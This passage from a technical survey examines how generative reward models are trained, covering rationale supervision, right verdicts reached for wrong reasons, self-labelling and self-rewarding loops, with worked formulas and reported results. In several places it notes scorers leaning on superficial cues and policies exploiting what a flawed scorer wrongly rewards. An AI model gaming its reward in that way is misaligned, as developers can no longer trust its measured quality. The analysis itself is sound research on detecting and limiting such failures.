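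We can't tell from these numbers whether on-policy text was the reason, because Su and colleagues did not compare RM-OPD with a student that imitated the specialists' own rationales. Much of the lead also depends on the two additions, the reweighting and the criteria. On the 12 sets used for the ablations, RM-OPD led joint reinforcement learning by 3.3 points, but it would have led by only 1.3 without the reweighting and about 1.6 without the criteria. Outside the three fields, RM-OPD gained on general chat but lost to joint reinforcement learning on one of two creative writing tests.

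The student also learns its teachers' confident mistakes, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of the problem, mostly for mathematics and code. A teacher may rate a student's wrong solution as plausible and fail to correct it. It may also assign a low probability to a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar approach, so that the student unlearns it.

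One remedy is to check each solution with an external verifier before using the teacher's probabilities. The student learns from the teacher only when the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does to a correct solution, or a lower one to an incorrect solution. A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.9% over six benchmarks with this rule and 44.0% without it. When longer answers were allowed, the averages were 53.7% and 50.9%.

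For a scorer, the external preference label could serve as the verifier. RM-OPD uses labels to train its specialists but not its student, so a specialist can teach the student the wrong verdict on a comparison even when the dataset contains the right one.

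## What correct labels leave uncorrected in the rationale

Checking a teacher against external labels can keep a scorer from learning wrong verdicts. Wrong reasons are harder to keep out, because a preference label shows only which of two responses is better, while a rationale may contain a dozen claims about them. Even if every label is external and correct, training can reinforce a right verdict reached for a wrong reason. It can also leave out comparisons the scorer always misjudges, and it doesn't directly address flaws the rationale never mentions.

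### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a scorer finds a sound reason in a share k of comparisons and always judges these correctly. In the others it guesses, and writes a plausible rationale for its guess. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, and the share of its right verdicts that are lucky guesses is

[(1 − k)/2] / a = (1 − a) / a.

If a scorer can judge half of its cases correctly and guesses at random between two verdicts on the rest, it will be right 75% of the time. A third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses, and their rationales will pass STaR's filter, which checks only the final answer. The filter works far better in mathematics, where guesses rarely succeed. If a solver can solve half of its problems and guesses the rest correctly once in 1,000 tries, only about 0.1% of its correct answers are lucky.

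*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports this contrast in real models. On a mathematics benchmark, right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with written reasons from expert annotators, right verdicts often came with critiques that did not match the annotators' main points. The mismatch affected 26% of the right verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those by a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Comparing a verdict with the label therefore gives good evidence for rejecting the rationale when they disagree, but much weaker evidence for accepting it when they agree.

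*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) calls a right verdict with a wrong reason "spurious correctness". In its example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The scorer rightly prefers the response that comforts the user, but it gives the response's bulleted list as the reason and never mentions empathy. To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference judgement for each comparison, working from three human reviews on HelpSteer3 and from the label alone on two other datasets. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each scorer's rationale contained the reasons that decided the reference judgement.

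Three models with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3 differed greatly in how often their right verdicts had mismatched reasons. The share was 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended thinking (76.0% accurate), 40.0% for Qwen3-14B (74.1%), and 59.0% for RRM-32B (74.7%), a judge trained with reinforcement learning. The guessing formula predicts between 32% and 35% for all three. GPT-5 is well below that range, probably because many of its disagreements with the labels came from careful judgement on matters of taste. RRM-32B is well above it. Unless the check rejected many valid reasons, RRM-32B must often have relied on cues, such as layout, that predict the label better than chance but aren't the reason for it. Such cues are worse than guesses because rationales built on them pass the filter more often.

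### How hard comparisons drop out

A comparison adds a rationale to the training data only if at least one sampled verdict is right. If the scorer judges it correctly with probability p, the chance of this in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With N = 15, a comparison the scorer judges correctly half the time is almost certain to stay in the training set. One it judges correctly 2% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%, of staying. If training uses every accepted rationale, the first comparison supplies an average of 7.5 rationales and the second 0.3.

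A scorer that can't tell which response is better picks the right one about half of the time. A scorer that is right only 2% of the time consistently prefers the wrong response, as it would if it always missed the flaw that decides the comparison. The filter therefore keeps the comparisons that the scorer is unsure about and loses most of those where it is systematically wrong. Drawing more samples can recover these, but a comparison with a 2% success rate needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of being kept, and the accepted rationale may reach the correct verdict only by mistake.

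Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If the scorer judges a comparison correctly only 2% of the time, all eight verdicts in a group of eight samples will be wrong 85% of the time, and the scorer then learns nothing from that comparison under GRPO. If exactly one verdict is right, GRPO gives that sample a weight of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, whether or not the rationale for the correct verdict is sound.

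*EnGRICH* describes a way to recover such comparisons. When every sampled verdict is wrong, the scorer revises one of its failed rationales without seeing the label, using a list of points that a good critique should cover and a note of which ones the rationale missed or got wrong. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed sample, and the scorer trains on it as if it had written the revision from the prompt and responses alone.

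Without this step, the average accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter scorer over seven benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. Most of the loss was on RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 59.9% to 55.7%. The revisions do not guarantee better reasons, because a revision that only switched which response it favored would also pass.

### Flaws the rationale never mentions

Let m be the probability that a rationale mentions a certain flaw, and let a₁ and a₀ be the scorer's accuracy with and without the mention. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is m·a₁ + (1 − m)·a₀. Write m as σ(z), where z is a number that training can raise or lower. The slope of the reward in z is then

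m(1 − m)(a₁ − a₀),

and it measures how strongly training pushes the scorer towards mentioning the flaw.

Suppose accuracy is 95% when the rationale mentions the flaw and 70% when it doesn't. The slope is 0.0525 if 30% of rationales mention the flaw, about 0.0025 if 1% do, and zero if none do. The critic in the earlier calculation example could learn this way from mistakes it sometimes mentions, but not from those it always misses. The slope is also zero when a₁ equals a₀. For example, if a response with a wrong calculation is also rude, and the scorer always rejects it for rudeness, mentioning the calculation adds no reward.

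A scorer may omit a flaw because it did not detect it, or may detect the flaw but not state it. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried to separate these cases. They trained language models to answer questions, to predict whether an answer had a flaw that someone could point out, and to write critiques. They then sampled two answers and compared choosing between them by the model's prediction with choosing by the severity of its critiques, after humans or an automatic checker had discarded invalid ones.

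On summarisation and 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, using the models' predictions to choose answers gave better results than using their critiques. This suggests that the models could detect problems that their critiques did not state. Critiques gave better results on addition and reading-comprehension questions. In summarisation, the gap between the two methods stayed about the same as the models grew.

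The gap is an imperfect measure of unstated knowledge. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless annotator's writing style and predict a flaw without knowing what it is. The critiques also benefited from the check, because it let a model raise objections it had little confidence in. The models had only supervised training, so the size of the gap in 2022 is weak evidence about current scorers.

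More recent work gives examples of both parts of the problem. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares critiques of photographs by people and by models. In one case, every human critic wanted more of the product in focus, while a small model described the shallow focus but praised it as a pleasing effect. Xi and colleagues show a critic that could detect an error in a solution after its first stage of training and, after the second, also gave advice that led to a correct repair. Neither example measures how common the problem is.

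### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If labels leave the reasons unchecked, developers can reward the reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does this with the human explanations in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate, concrete reasons, such as "response A leaves out the product's name". The scorer under test lists five reasons of its own, and another model matches the two lists one to one, so that a single vague remark cannot count several times. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons with a match. The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4.

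For training, Wang and colleagues used a version that rewards putting the important reasons first. With H human reasons, the rationale reward is

(1/H) Σₖ (matches among the first k reasons) / k,

where the sum runs over the positions k that hold a match. If there are four human reasons and the scorer matches two of them in first and third place, it earns (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. In fourth and fifth place, the same two matches earn 0.16. This reward is multiplied by 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

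The multiplication matters because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the scorer began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Under that reward, a rationale gets the same reward whichever response the scorer picks, so training doesn't encourage the verdict to match the reasons.

Lai and colleagues used a simpler reward, which is 1 if the verdict is right and the rationale matches the reference judgement, and 0 otherwise. The table compares both methods with training on the verdict alone.

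| Measure | Scorer | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 (higher is better) | Wang and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing (higher is better) | Wang and colleagues | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Right verdicts with mismatched reasons, HelpSteer3 (lower is better) | Lai and colleagues, 14B | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
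| Right verdicts with mismatched reasons, HelpSteer3 (lower is better) | Lai and colleagues, 8B | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

Training on correct labels alone made the reasons worse in three of the four rows. Wang and colleagues found that the scorer replaced demanding checks with easier remarks. Under this training, the share of reasons with praise for one response but no comparison to the other rose from 18% to 62%. It fell to almost zero when the reward included the rationale. The verdict reward was nearly identical in the two runs throughout training, so a developer who tracked only that reward would have missed the difference.

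The improvement transferred poorly to creative writing, where rationale consistency rose only slightly. Lai and colleagues' strict reward may also leave more hard comparisons with no rewarded samples. If 40% of right verdicts fail the rationale check, a sample with a 2% chance of reaching the right verdict has only a 1.2% chance of earning a reward. The chance that at least one of 15 samples earns a reward then falls from 26% to 17%.

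Both methods need a reference explanation for each training comparison. *Judging the Justification* does without one and treats a rationale as a certificate for its verdict. It scores three properties:

- soundness, meaning that the claims are true of the responses and follow from one another
- coverage, meaning that they address the issues that should decide the comparison, as listed by a model that has not seen the rationale
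- decision support, meaning that the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The total is the geometric mean, so a high score on one property cannot make up for a zero on another.

In one comparison, the user asks how many hours a beam of light needs to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives the correct 6.62 hours, and response B gives about five minutes. Two sampled rationales ended with a verdict for A. One identified B's conversion error and scored 0.94 for soundness and 1 for each of the other two properties, with an overall score of 0.98. The other called B's answer factually correct and preferred A mainly for its presentation. It scored 0.23 for soundness and 0.5 and 1 for the other properties, with an overall score of 0.49. Because both verdicts are the same, the label can't be used to tell the rationales apart, but the method can train the scorer to prefer the first.

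It draws eight judgements of each comparison, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If all eight verdicts are right, it pairs the best rationale with the worst, provided their scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from these all-correct comparisons, so large differences in rationale quality were common even among right verdicts. If all eight verdicts are wrong, it discards the comparison, so this training set lacks the hardest cases too.

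After training, the share of individual reasons that did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Unsupported claims that a response was more correct fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. On Wang and colleagues' human reasons, the average-precision score rose from 0.206 to 0.262, even though training used no human explanations. Training without the same-verdict pairs gave a score of 0.221.

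*Judging the Justification* also tests whether rationales respond to evidence, by editing one response so that an important issue changes. The trained Llama scorer updated its assessment of the issue in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5% before training. This is evidence that the rationale depends on what the response says, but, as the paper acknowledges, it does not establish that the scorer bases its verdict on the rationale.

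### Do flawed rationales matter if the verdicts are right?

A policy in training usually receives only the scorer's verdict, so flawed rationales may do no harm if the verdicts stay accurate on new comparisons. A rationale that differs from the reference may also be valid, since there can be several good reasons to prefer a response.

One way to test this reply is to measure accuracy on benchmarks from other sources. Each table cell gives accuracy after training on verdicts alone, then accuracy with rationale supervision added.

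| Scorer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 83.6 → 86.7 | 70.0 → 79.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 → 87.1 | 75.7 → 82.0 |
| *Judging the Justification*, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 → 67.0 | 39.1 → 42.6 |
| *Judging the Justification*, Qwen3-8B | 73.5 → 76.2 | 48.3 → 52.0 |

(For *Judging the Justification*, the JudgeBench figures count a verdict only if it is right in both orders of the responses.)

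Better supervision of reasons came with better verdicts in every case, but that does not prove that bad reasons had been causing the errors. Wang and colleagues' rationale reward adds human explanations that the verdict-only scorer never uses. It also gives GRPO a training signal when all sampled verdicts are right. Part of the gain may come from this extra information.

*EnGRICH* supports this more cautious reading. It compares a rationale reward like Wang and colleagues' with a verdict-only reward. With Gemma 3 12B, the rationale reward averaged 66.6% over seven benchmarks, against 67.4% for the verdict-only reward, and the policies trained with the two scorers were about equally good. However, only 12,000 of the 60,000 training comparisons had human critiques, so the rationale reward did nearly as well with a fifth of the data. The result also suggests that a developer with many labels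 and few explanations loses little by ignoring the explanations, unless the developer can extend them to the other comparisons. *EnGRICH*'s own method does extend them, and it averaged 70.3%.

Training a policy is a harder test of a scorer, because the policy can exploit whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy once with Qwen3-14B as the scorer and once with RRM-32B, which is almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated with RRM-32B, which had more mismatched rationales. They also report that the quality of the resulting policies correlated at 0.95 with the share of comparisons that had both a right verdict and a matching rationale, but at only 0.37 with accuracy alone.

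This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six scorers, which are closely related, Lai and colleagues' published figures give correlations of 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was also a good guide within this group, though six scorers are too few to say much about either correlation. RRM-32B also differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training, so its rationales may not be what ruined the policy.

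The closest comparison is between the two 8-billion-parameter scorers that Lai and colleagues trained. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks. The policy trained with the rationale-supervised scorer averaged 59.7 over eight tests, while the policy trained with the other scorer averaged 57.6. The first policy scored lower on one instruction-following test, 26.9 against 30.3. The policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter scorers averaged 61.7 and 59.4, respectively.

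Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage on creative writing, where their policy scored 69.1% against 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, it led 21.2% to 19.1%, but the confidence intervals overlap. These results suggest that flawed rationales can do harm even when benchmark accuracy is high, though the measured harm is mostly a few points.

### Blind spots in the checker

All of these methods rely on a model to check the rationales, and that model can also miss certain kinds of errors. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested three models as checkers on 49 critiques that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Without a human critique for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 36 of them, GPT-5 mini about 24 and GPT-4o mini about 13, which is worse than random guessing. When the models could compare a critique's core arguments with those in a human critique,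 the numbers rose to 45, 42 and 36, so matching two lists of reasons is evidently much easier than deciding whether a reason is sound.

A reference written by a model removes some of that advantage. In Lai and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and also judged whether rationales matched them. When it reached the right verdict on HelpSteer3, its own reasons failed to match the reference in only 5.6% of cases, less than half the rate of the next-best model. Gemini 3 Pro may be the best judge, or it may favor reasons like its own. Humans checked its matching on 53 rationales, but Qwen3-14B wrote all of them, so the check could not detect such a preference.

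Omissions are as hard for checkers as for scorers. The model that lists the important issues in *Judging the Justification* found only 29% of those that human annotators had listed, and the larger GPT-4o found 30%. A rationale can therefore get a perfect coverage score while leaving out most of what people considered important. In controlled tests, the combined score detected 90% of rationales with invented evidence but only 67% of those with key issues removed.

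Using the scorer's own model to check its rationales adds a further risk, because a model may be worse at finding errors in its own reasoning. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about audio, reports that only two of its critics did better on their own reasoning than on other models' reasoning, and some of the strongest critics did clearly worse on their own.

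Human explanations are incomplete too. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and asked others to find as many problems as they could. These readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when given eight critiques written by a model.

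## When the scorer also supplies its own labels

A scorer can also train using only self-labels, which many papers call pseudo-labels. They are easy to produce and available even where people cannot judge reliably.

A scorer that labels its own training data lacks the expert labels that DAgger's guarantee requires. If it misses a calculation error and ranks the response containing it higher, that ranking enters the training data as a correct label.

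When the self-label is a majority vote, reinforcement learning rewards each verdict that agrees with the majority. This moves the scorer towards the verdict it already favors, right or wrong. If six of eight verdicts on a comparison are wrong, GRPO makes the wrong verdict more likely, whereas an external label would make it less likely.

### Confirmation bias

Researchers in image recognition often have only a few labelled images and let the model label the rest. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe how a model can predict the wrong class for an image, train on that prediction, become more confident in it and then be harder to correct. They call this overfitting to incorrect self-labels "confirmation bias".

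On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain self-labelling with 4,000 true labels had an error rate of 11.4%. The error fell to 7.2% when Arazo and colleagues trained on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Such blending makes a model less confident. With only 500 true labels, the error was 32.1% even with blending. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem with plain self-labelling, because it was high when the network fitted its own predictions.

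*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer true labels. Most of the overfitting may happen early in training, and starting with more accurate self-labels improved the final model.

### When self-training removes errors

Self-training can also correct mistakes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, a model becomes more accurate than the labels it trains on. One condition is that training penalises the model for treating neighbours differently, where neighbours are inputs that small permitted changes can make identical. For a scorer, two wordings of the same comparison could be neighbours.

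The main condition is called expansion. Take any sufficiently small set V of inputs that share a correct label. Together with its neighbours, it must be at least c times as large as V alone:

P(V and its neighbours) ≥ c · P(V).

The original labels must be wrong on less than a third of each class, and c must be greater than 3. In the final bound, c can be no larger than one divided by the highest error rate in any class. The new model's error is then at most

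2/(c − 1) · (error of the original labels) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where μ limits the share of inputs that a small change can move into a different class. If the original labels are wrong on 10% of each class, c is 6 and μ is zero, the error falls to 4% or less.

The proof starts from a new model that repeats the original mistakes on a set V. Since the model gives neighbours the same label, it must also mislabel the correctly labelled neighbours of V, which outnumber V under expansion. The model would therefore fit the labels better by correcting its mistakes on V.

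This argument works for mistakes scattered among similar inputs with correct labels. If a scorer misjudges one wording of a comparison but gets most other wordings right, training on the others can correct the mistake. But if the scorer never penalizes missing units in physics answers, rewording an answer produces another input with the same wrong label. These mislabelled inputs have few correctly labelled neighbours, so c is close to 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the overall error rate is below one third.

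μ is also hard to keep small in judging tasks, because changing a single digit can reverse the correct verdict. If that were true of 10% of comparisons, the second term would add 24 percentage points to the bound in the example. Developers can reduce μ by counting only rewordings that preserve the meaning as neighbours, but someone then has to decide which ones do.

### A model of majority voting

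A simple model shows both effects at once. Suppose a scorer gives nine independent verdicts on every input and uses the majority as the label. If each verdict is right with probability p, the label is right with probability

Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the nine verdicts. This gives 0.73 for p = 0.6 and 0.27 for p = 0.4.

Now suppose 70% of inputs are of type A and 30% are of type B, and the scorer judges type A correctly 60% of the time and type B 40% of the time. Assume that after each round of training, its accuracy on each type equals the accuracy of the labels for that type.

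| Rounds of training | Accuracy on the first kind | Accuracy on the second kind | Overall accuracy | Chance that two verdicts on an input agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 59.3% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 70.0% | 99.98% |

Overall accuracy rises by 16 points, but on 30% of inputs almost all of the scorer's verdicts become wrong. Agreement between verdicts cannot be used to identify these inputs, because it is the same for them as for the others in every round.

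The loop also makes later correction harder. Before the first round, 15 verdicts on an input of the second kind have a 99.95% chance of including at least one correct verdict, which a filter with external labels could keep. After three rounds, that chance is about 0.15%.

In this model, final accuracy is the share of inputs on which the scorer was right more than half the time at the start, so overall accuracy can fall. If a scorer starts out right 95% of the time on 55% of inputs and 45% of the time on the rest, its accuracy drops from 72.5% to 55%.

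The model leaves out the possibility that training on the first kind of input improves the scorer's judgement of the second. If that raised accuracy on the second kind from 40% to above 50% before the scorer learned the wrong labels, later rounds would correct its errors on those inputs too.

The same sharpening can happen without a vote. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a loop in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the model. If training fits these rewards exactly, with a weight of 1 on staying close to the previous model, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. The guarantees do not directly cover a scorer's written verdicts, because the reward in this loop is a log-probability.

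### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

Two systems from 2024 were early attempts to let a language model supply its own rewards. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama 2 70B and some human data, including 1,630 examples that taught the model to judge. The model itself had written the rationales and scores in these examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only examples whose scores agreed with human rankings.

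In each round, the model wrote four responses to a prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. DPO then trained the model to prefer the response with the highest average score over the one with the lowest. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 judges, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%.

The model also became a more accurate judge, mainly through training on the 1,630 human-ranked examples, which raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. These rounds trained the model to write responses, not judgements, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it judged better because it had become better at following instructions generally.

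However, the average length of the model's answers more than doubled, which may have raised its win rate. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three versions of the model and expected the improvement to level off.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trained the judge on labels from the model itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote responses, judged each one 11 times, and then acted as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgements in pairs. Training favored the judgements that won these comparisons. After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. A version that did not train the judge reached 35.5%.

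The judge's faults grew quickly, much as a moderate tendency became almost universal in the voting model. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63% of cases at first and in 98% after one round of training. When two judgements gave the same score, its preference for the first one rose from 48% to 88%. The judge also became more generous. Its average score for responses by the original, untrained model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although the quality of those responses had not changed.

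The judge was trained only in the first two of the four rounds, and the paper attributes the lack of further progress in the third to the bias towards first position. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. On pairs of responses that the judge had selected itself, its final agreement with GPT-4 was 64.5%, compared with 64.4% for the version without judge training. The higher win rate is therefore weak evidence of a better judge.

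The survey by Silva and colleagues describes a related method, Self-Rationalization, which can use true labels, a meta-judge or a majority vote to choose between a model's judgements. Only the true labels are an outside check, and the survey lists biases shared between models as an open problem for meta-judging.

### ConsistRM

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, apply self-labels to generative reward models. They try to stabilise the labels by combining the scorer's current verdicts with its past labels. A verdict counts as −1 if it favors the first response and +1 if it favors the second. The new label is

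sign(average of the eight current verdicts + average of the past labels for this comparison).

Suppose five of eight current verdicts favor the first response, and three of four past labels favor the second. If each choice of the first response counts as −1 and each choice of the second as +1, the verdicts average −0.25 and the past labels average 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the second response gets the label. If the sum is zero, the comparison produces no reward.

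A verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not. Critiques with a matching verdict can earn another 0.1 if they resemble the scorer's other critiques of the same comparison. A separate model turns each critique into a vector to measure this similarity.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks. All the trained versions used comparisons from HelpSteer3.

| Training | RewardBench | PPE | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
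|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with majority-vote labels | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| Current-plus-past labels | 84.9 | 64.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| Current-plus-past labels and similarity reward (ConsistRM) | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |

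ConsistRM scored one point higher than training on human labels, but it also used the similarity reward. Without that reward, training on self-labels scored 72.2, slightly below the 72.5 for human labels. The experiment did not test human labels with the similarity reward, so it cannot show that self-labels are better.

Liang and colleagues also used human labels to select the training data. They removed every comparison on which all eight of the scorer's verdicts matched the human label. The procedure therefore depends more on human annotation than its description as training without human labels suggests.

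They report that the self-labels' accuracy rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. The starting accuracy is surprisingly high, because removing comparisons that a scorer always gets right should lower its accuracy on the rest. In Lai and colleagues' test, even the larger Qwen3-14B was right on only 74.1% of HelpSteer3 comparisons. The reported accuracy may be for a different set of comparisons.

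Without the past labels, average accuracy was 70.4%, below that of the untrained model. Past labels limit drift by tying the scorer to its earlier judgements, but they also make early mistakes harder to correct. If every past label for a comparison is wrongly −1, all eight current verdicts must be +1 just to bring the sum to zero.

### Rewarding critiques that agree

The similarity reward also causes a problem when most critiques share an error. Suppose a response contains a wrong calculation, and the scorer favors it in all eight verdicts. In seven critiques the scorer praises the response's clarity, and in the eighth it calls one of the numbers doubtful. If only the verdicts were rewarded, all eight samples would get the same reward, and the scorer would learn nothing from them under GRPO.

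With the similarity reward, the samples no longer all earn the same reward. If four critiques receive the extra 0.1, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO then gives the four most typical critiques a weight of +1 and the others −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small bonus produces weights this large whenever the verdicts are unanimous. The critique with the doubt is probably among the less typical ones, so training makes such doubts rarer, even though they might have led the scorer to the right verdict later.

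Agreement can also be a sign of quality. When Liang and colleagues added a reward for the least similar half of the critiques, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter scorer fell from 56.1% to 50.6% on JudgeBench, although it rose from 80.3% to 81.2% on RewardBench. Unusual critiques may often be unusual because they are wrong. If so, the similarity reward can improve average accuracy and still suppress the few critiques that are right where most are wrong.

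Liang and colleagues also removed the comparisons with incorrect self-labels and retrained the scorer. Average accuracy barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%, and they conclude that these labels had limited influence. But removing a comparison does not teach the scorer the right verdict, so both versions could still miss the same flaws. A better test would count how many critiques of the comparisons with incorrect self-labels mention the decisive flaw before and after training.

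### Consistency without better judgement

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a model that rewards its own arguments makes better moral judgements. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Because the judge shared the policy's weights, it changed with the policy at every step.

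They first checked the judge against human ratings of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. When it picked the same argument in both orders, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93.3% where people had a strong preference and 55.0% where they had almost none. A much larger Gemma model agreed 80.4% of the time, so the small judge seemed a reasonable source of rewards.

Training made the model more consistent. On ambiguous moral choices, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a test that asks for the moral of a fable. The model also accepted a user's framing of a personal problem more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. It sided with the person telling the story at about the same rate as before.

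Adding four arbitrary examples to the untrained model's prompt also reduced order-dependent verdicts, to 4.3%, so the gain in consistency did not require training. When judging human-written arguments, the model changed its choice with the order in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before. When the trained and untrained models both gave a stable choice, they agreed with people equally often.

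People rated only human-written arguments, not those the model wrote in training. On the model's arguments, the reward favored words such as "must" and "should", which became much more common. Agreement with people on one set of arguments therefore did not guarantee a useful reward on another, which is a form of response shift. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once and did not try a fixed judge, so self-judging may not be the cause. In two variants of the training, consistency also increased but judgement did not improve.

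Self-judging can work better when it is only part of the reward. In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about recordings, using a recent copy of the model to compare its lines of reasoning. They also rewarded correct answers and replaced the copy only if the newer model was at least as accurate on a training sample. These checks against true answers limited how far the training loop could drift. The model scored 76.1% on an audio benchmark, compared with 74.6% for one trained without self-judging.

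### The case for self-labels

The strongest results for self-labels come from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They argue that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so training only needs to bring them out. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole dataset together by searching for labels with a high value of

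α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The second rules out contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A. α sets the relative weight of the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight, and then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the total and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it does not get stuck. When the search started instead with the model's separate verdicts on every example, it often got stuck in a poor solution.

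The method matched training on correct labels at detecting false claims in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and at checking solutions to school math problems. On Alpaca, a set of preference comparisons, it beat training on labels from individual crowdworkers. When guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. External labels can be worse than self-labels when people judge the task poorly.

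Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 self-labelled comparisons and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant performed about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such results. It treats the pretrained model as prior knowledge about which sets of labels are plausible, and argues that no other available source of such knowledge gives a better worst-case guarantee. It calls the full procedure semi-supervised because only the search for labels is unsupervised. What the model learned in pretraining can replace some of an expert's knowledge, although nobody wrote the pretraining text to correct the scorer's mistakes.

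Coherent labels can still describe the wrong concept. Suppose a model assigns each label a probability of 0.90, given the others, when the labels follow quality, and 0.95 when they follow length. Over 1,000 comparisons, the log-probabilities sum to −105 and −51, so the search selects the length-based labels, which also contain no contradictions. In a test designed to be impossible, Wen and colleagues defined poems that mentioned the sun as better, and their method did no better than guessing because the model's concept of a good poem did not include that preference.

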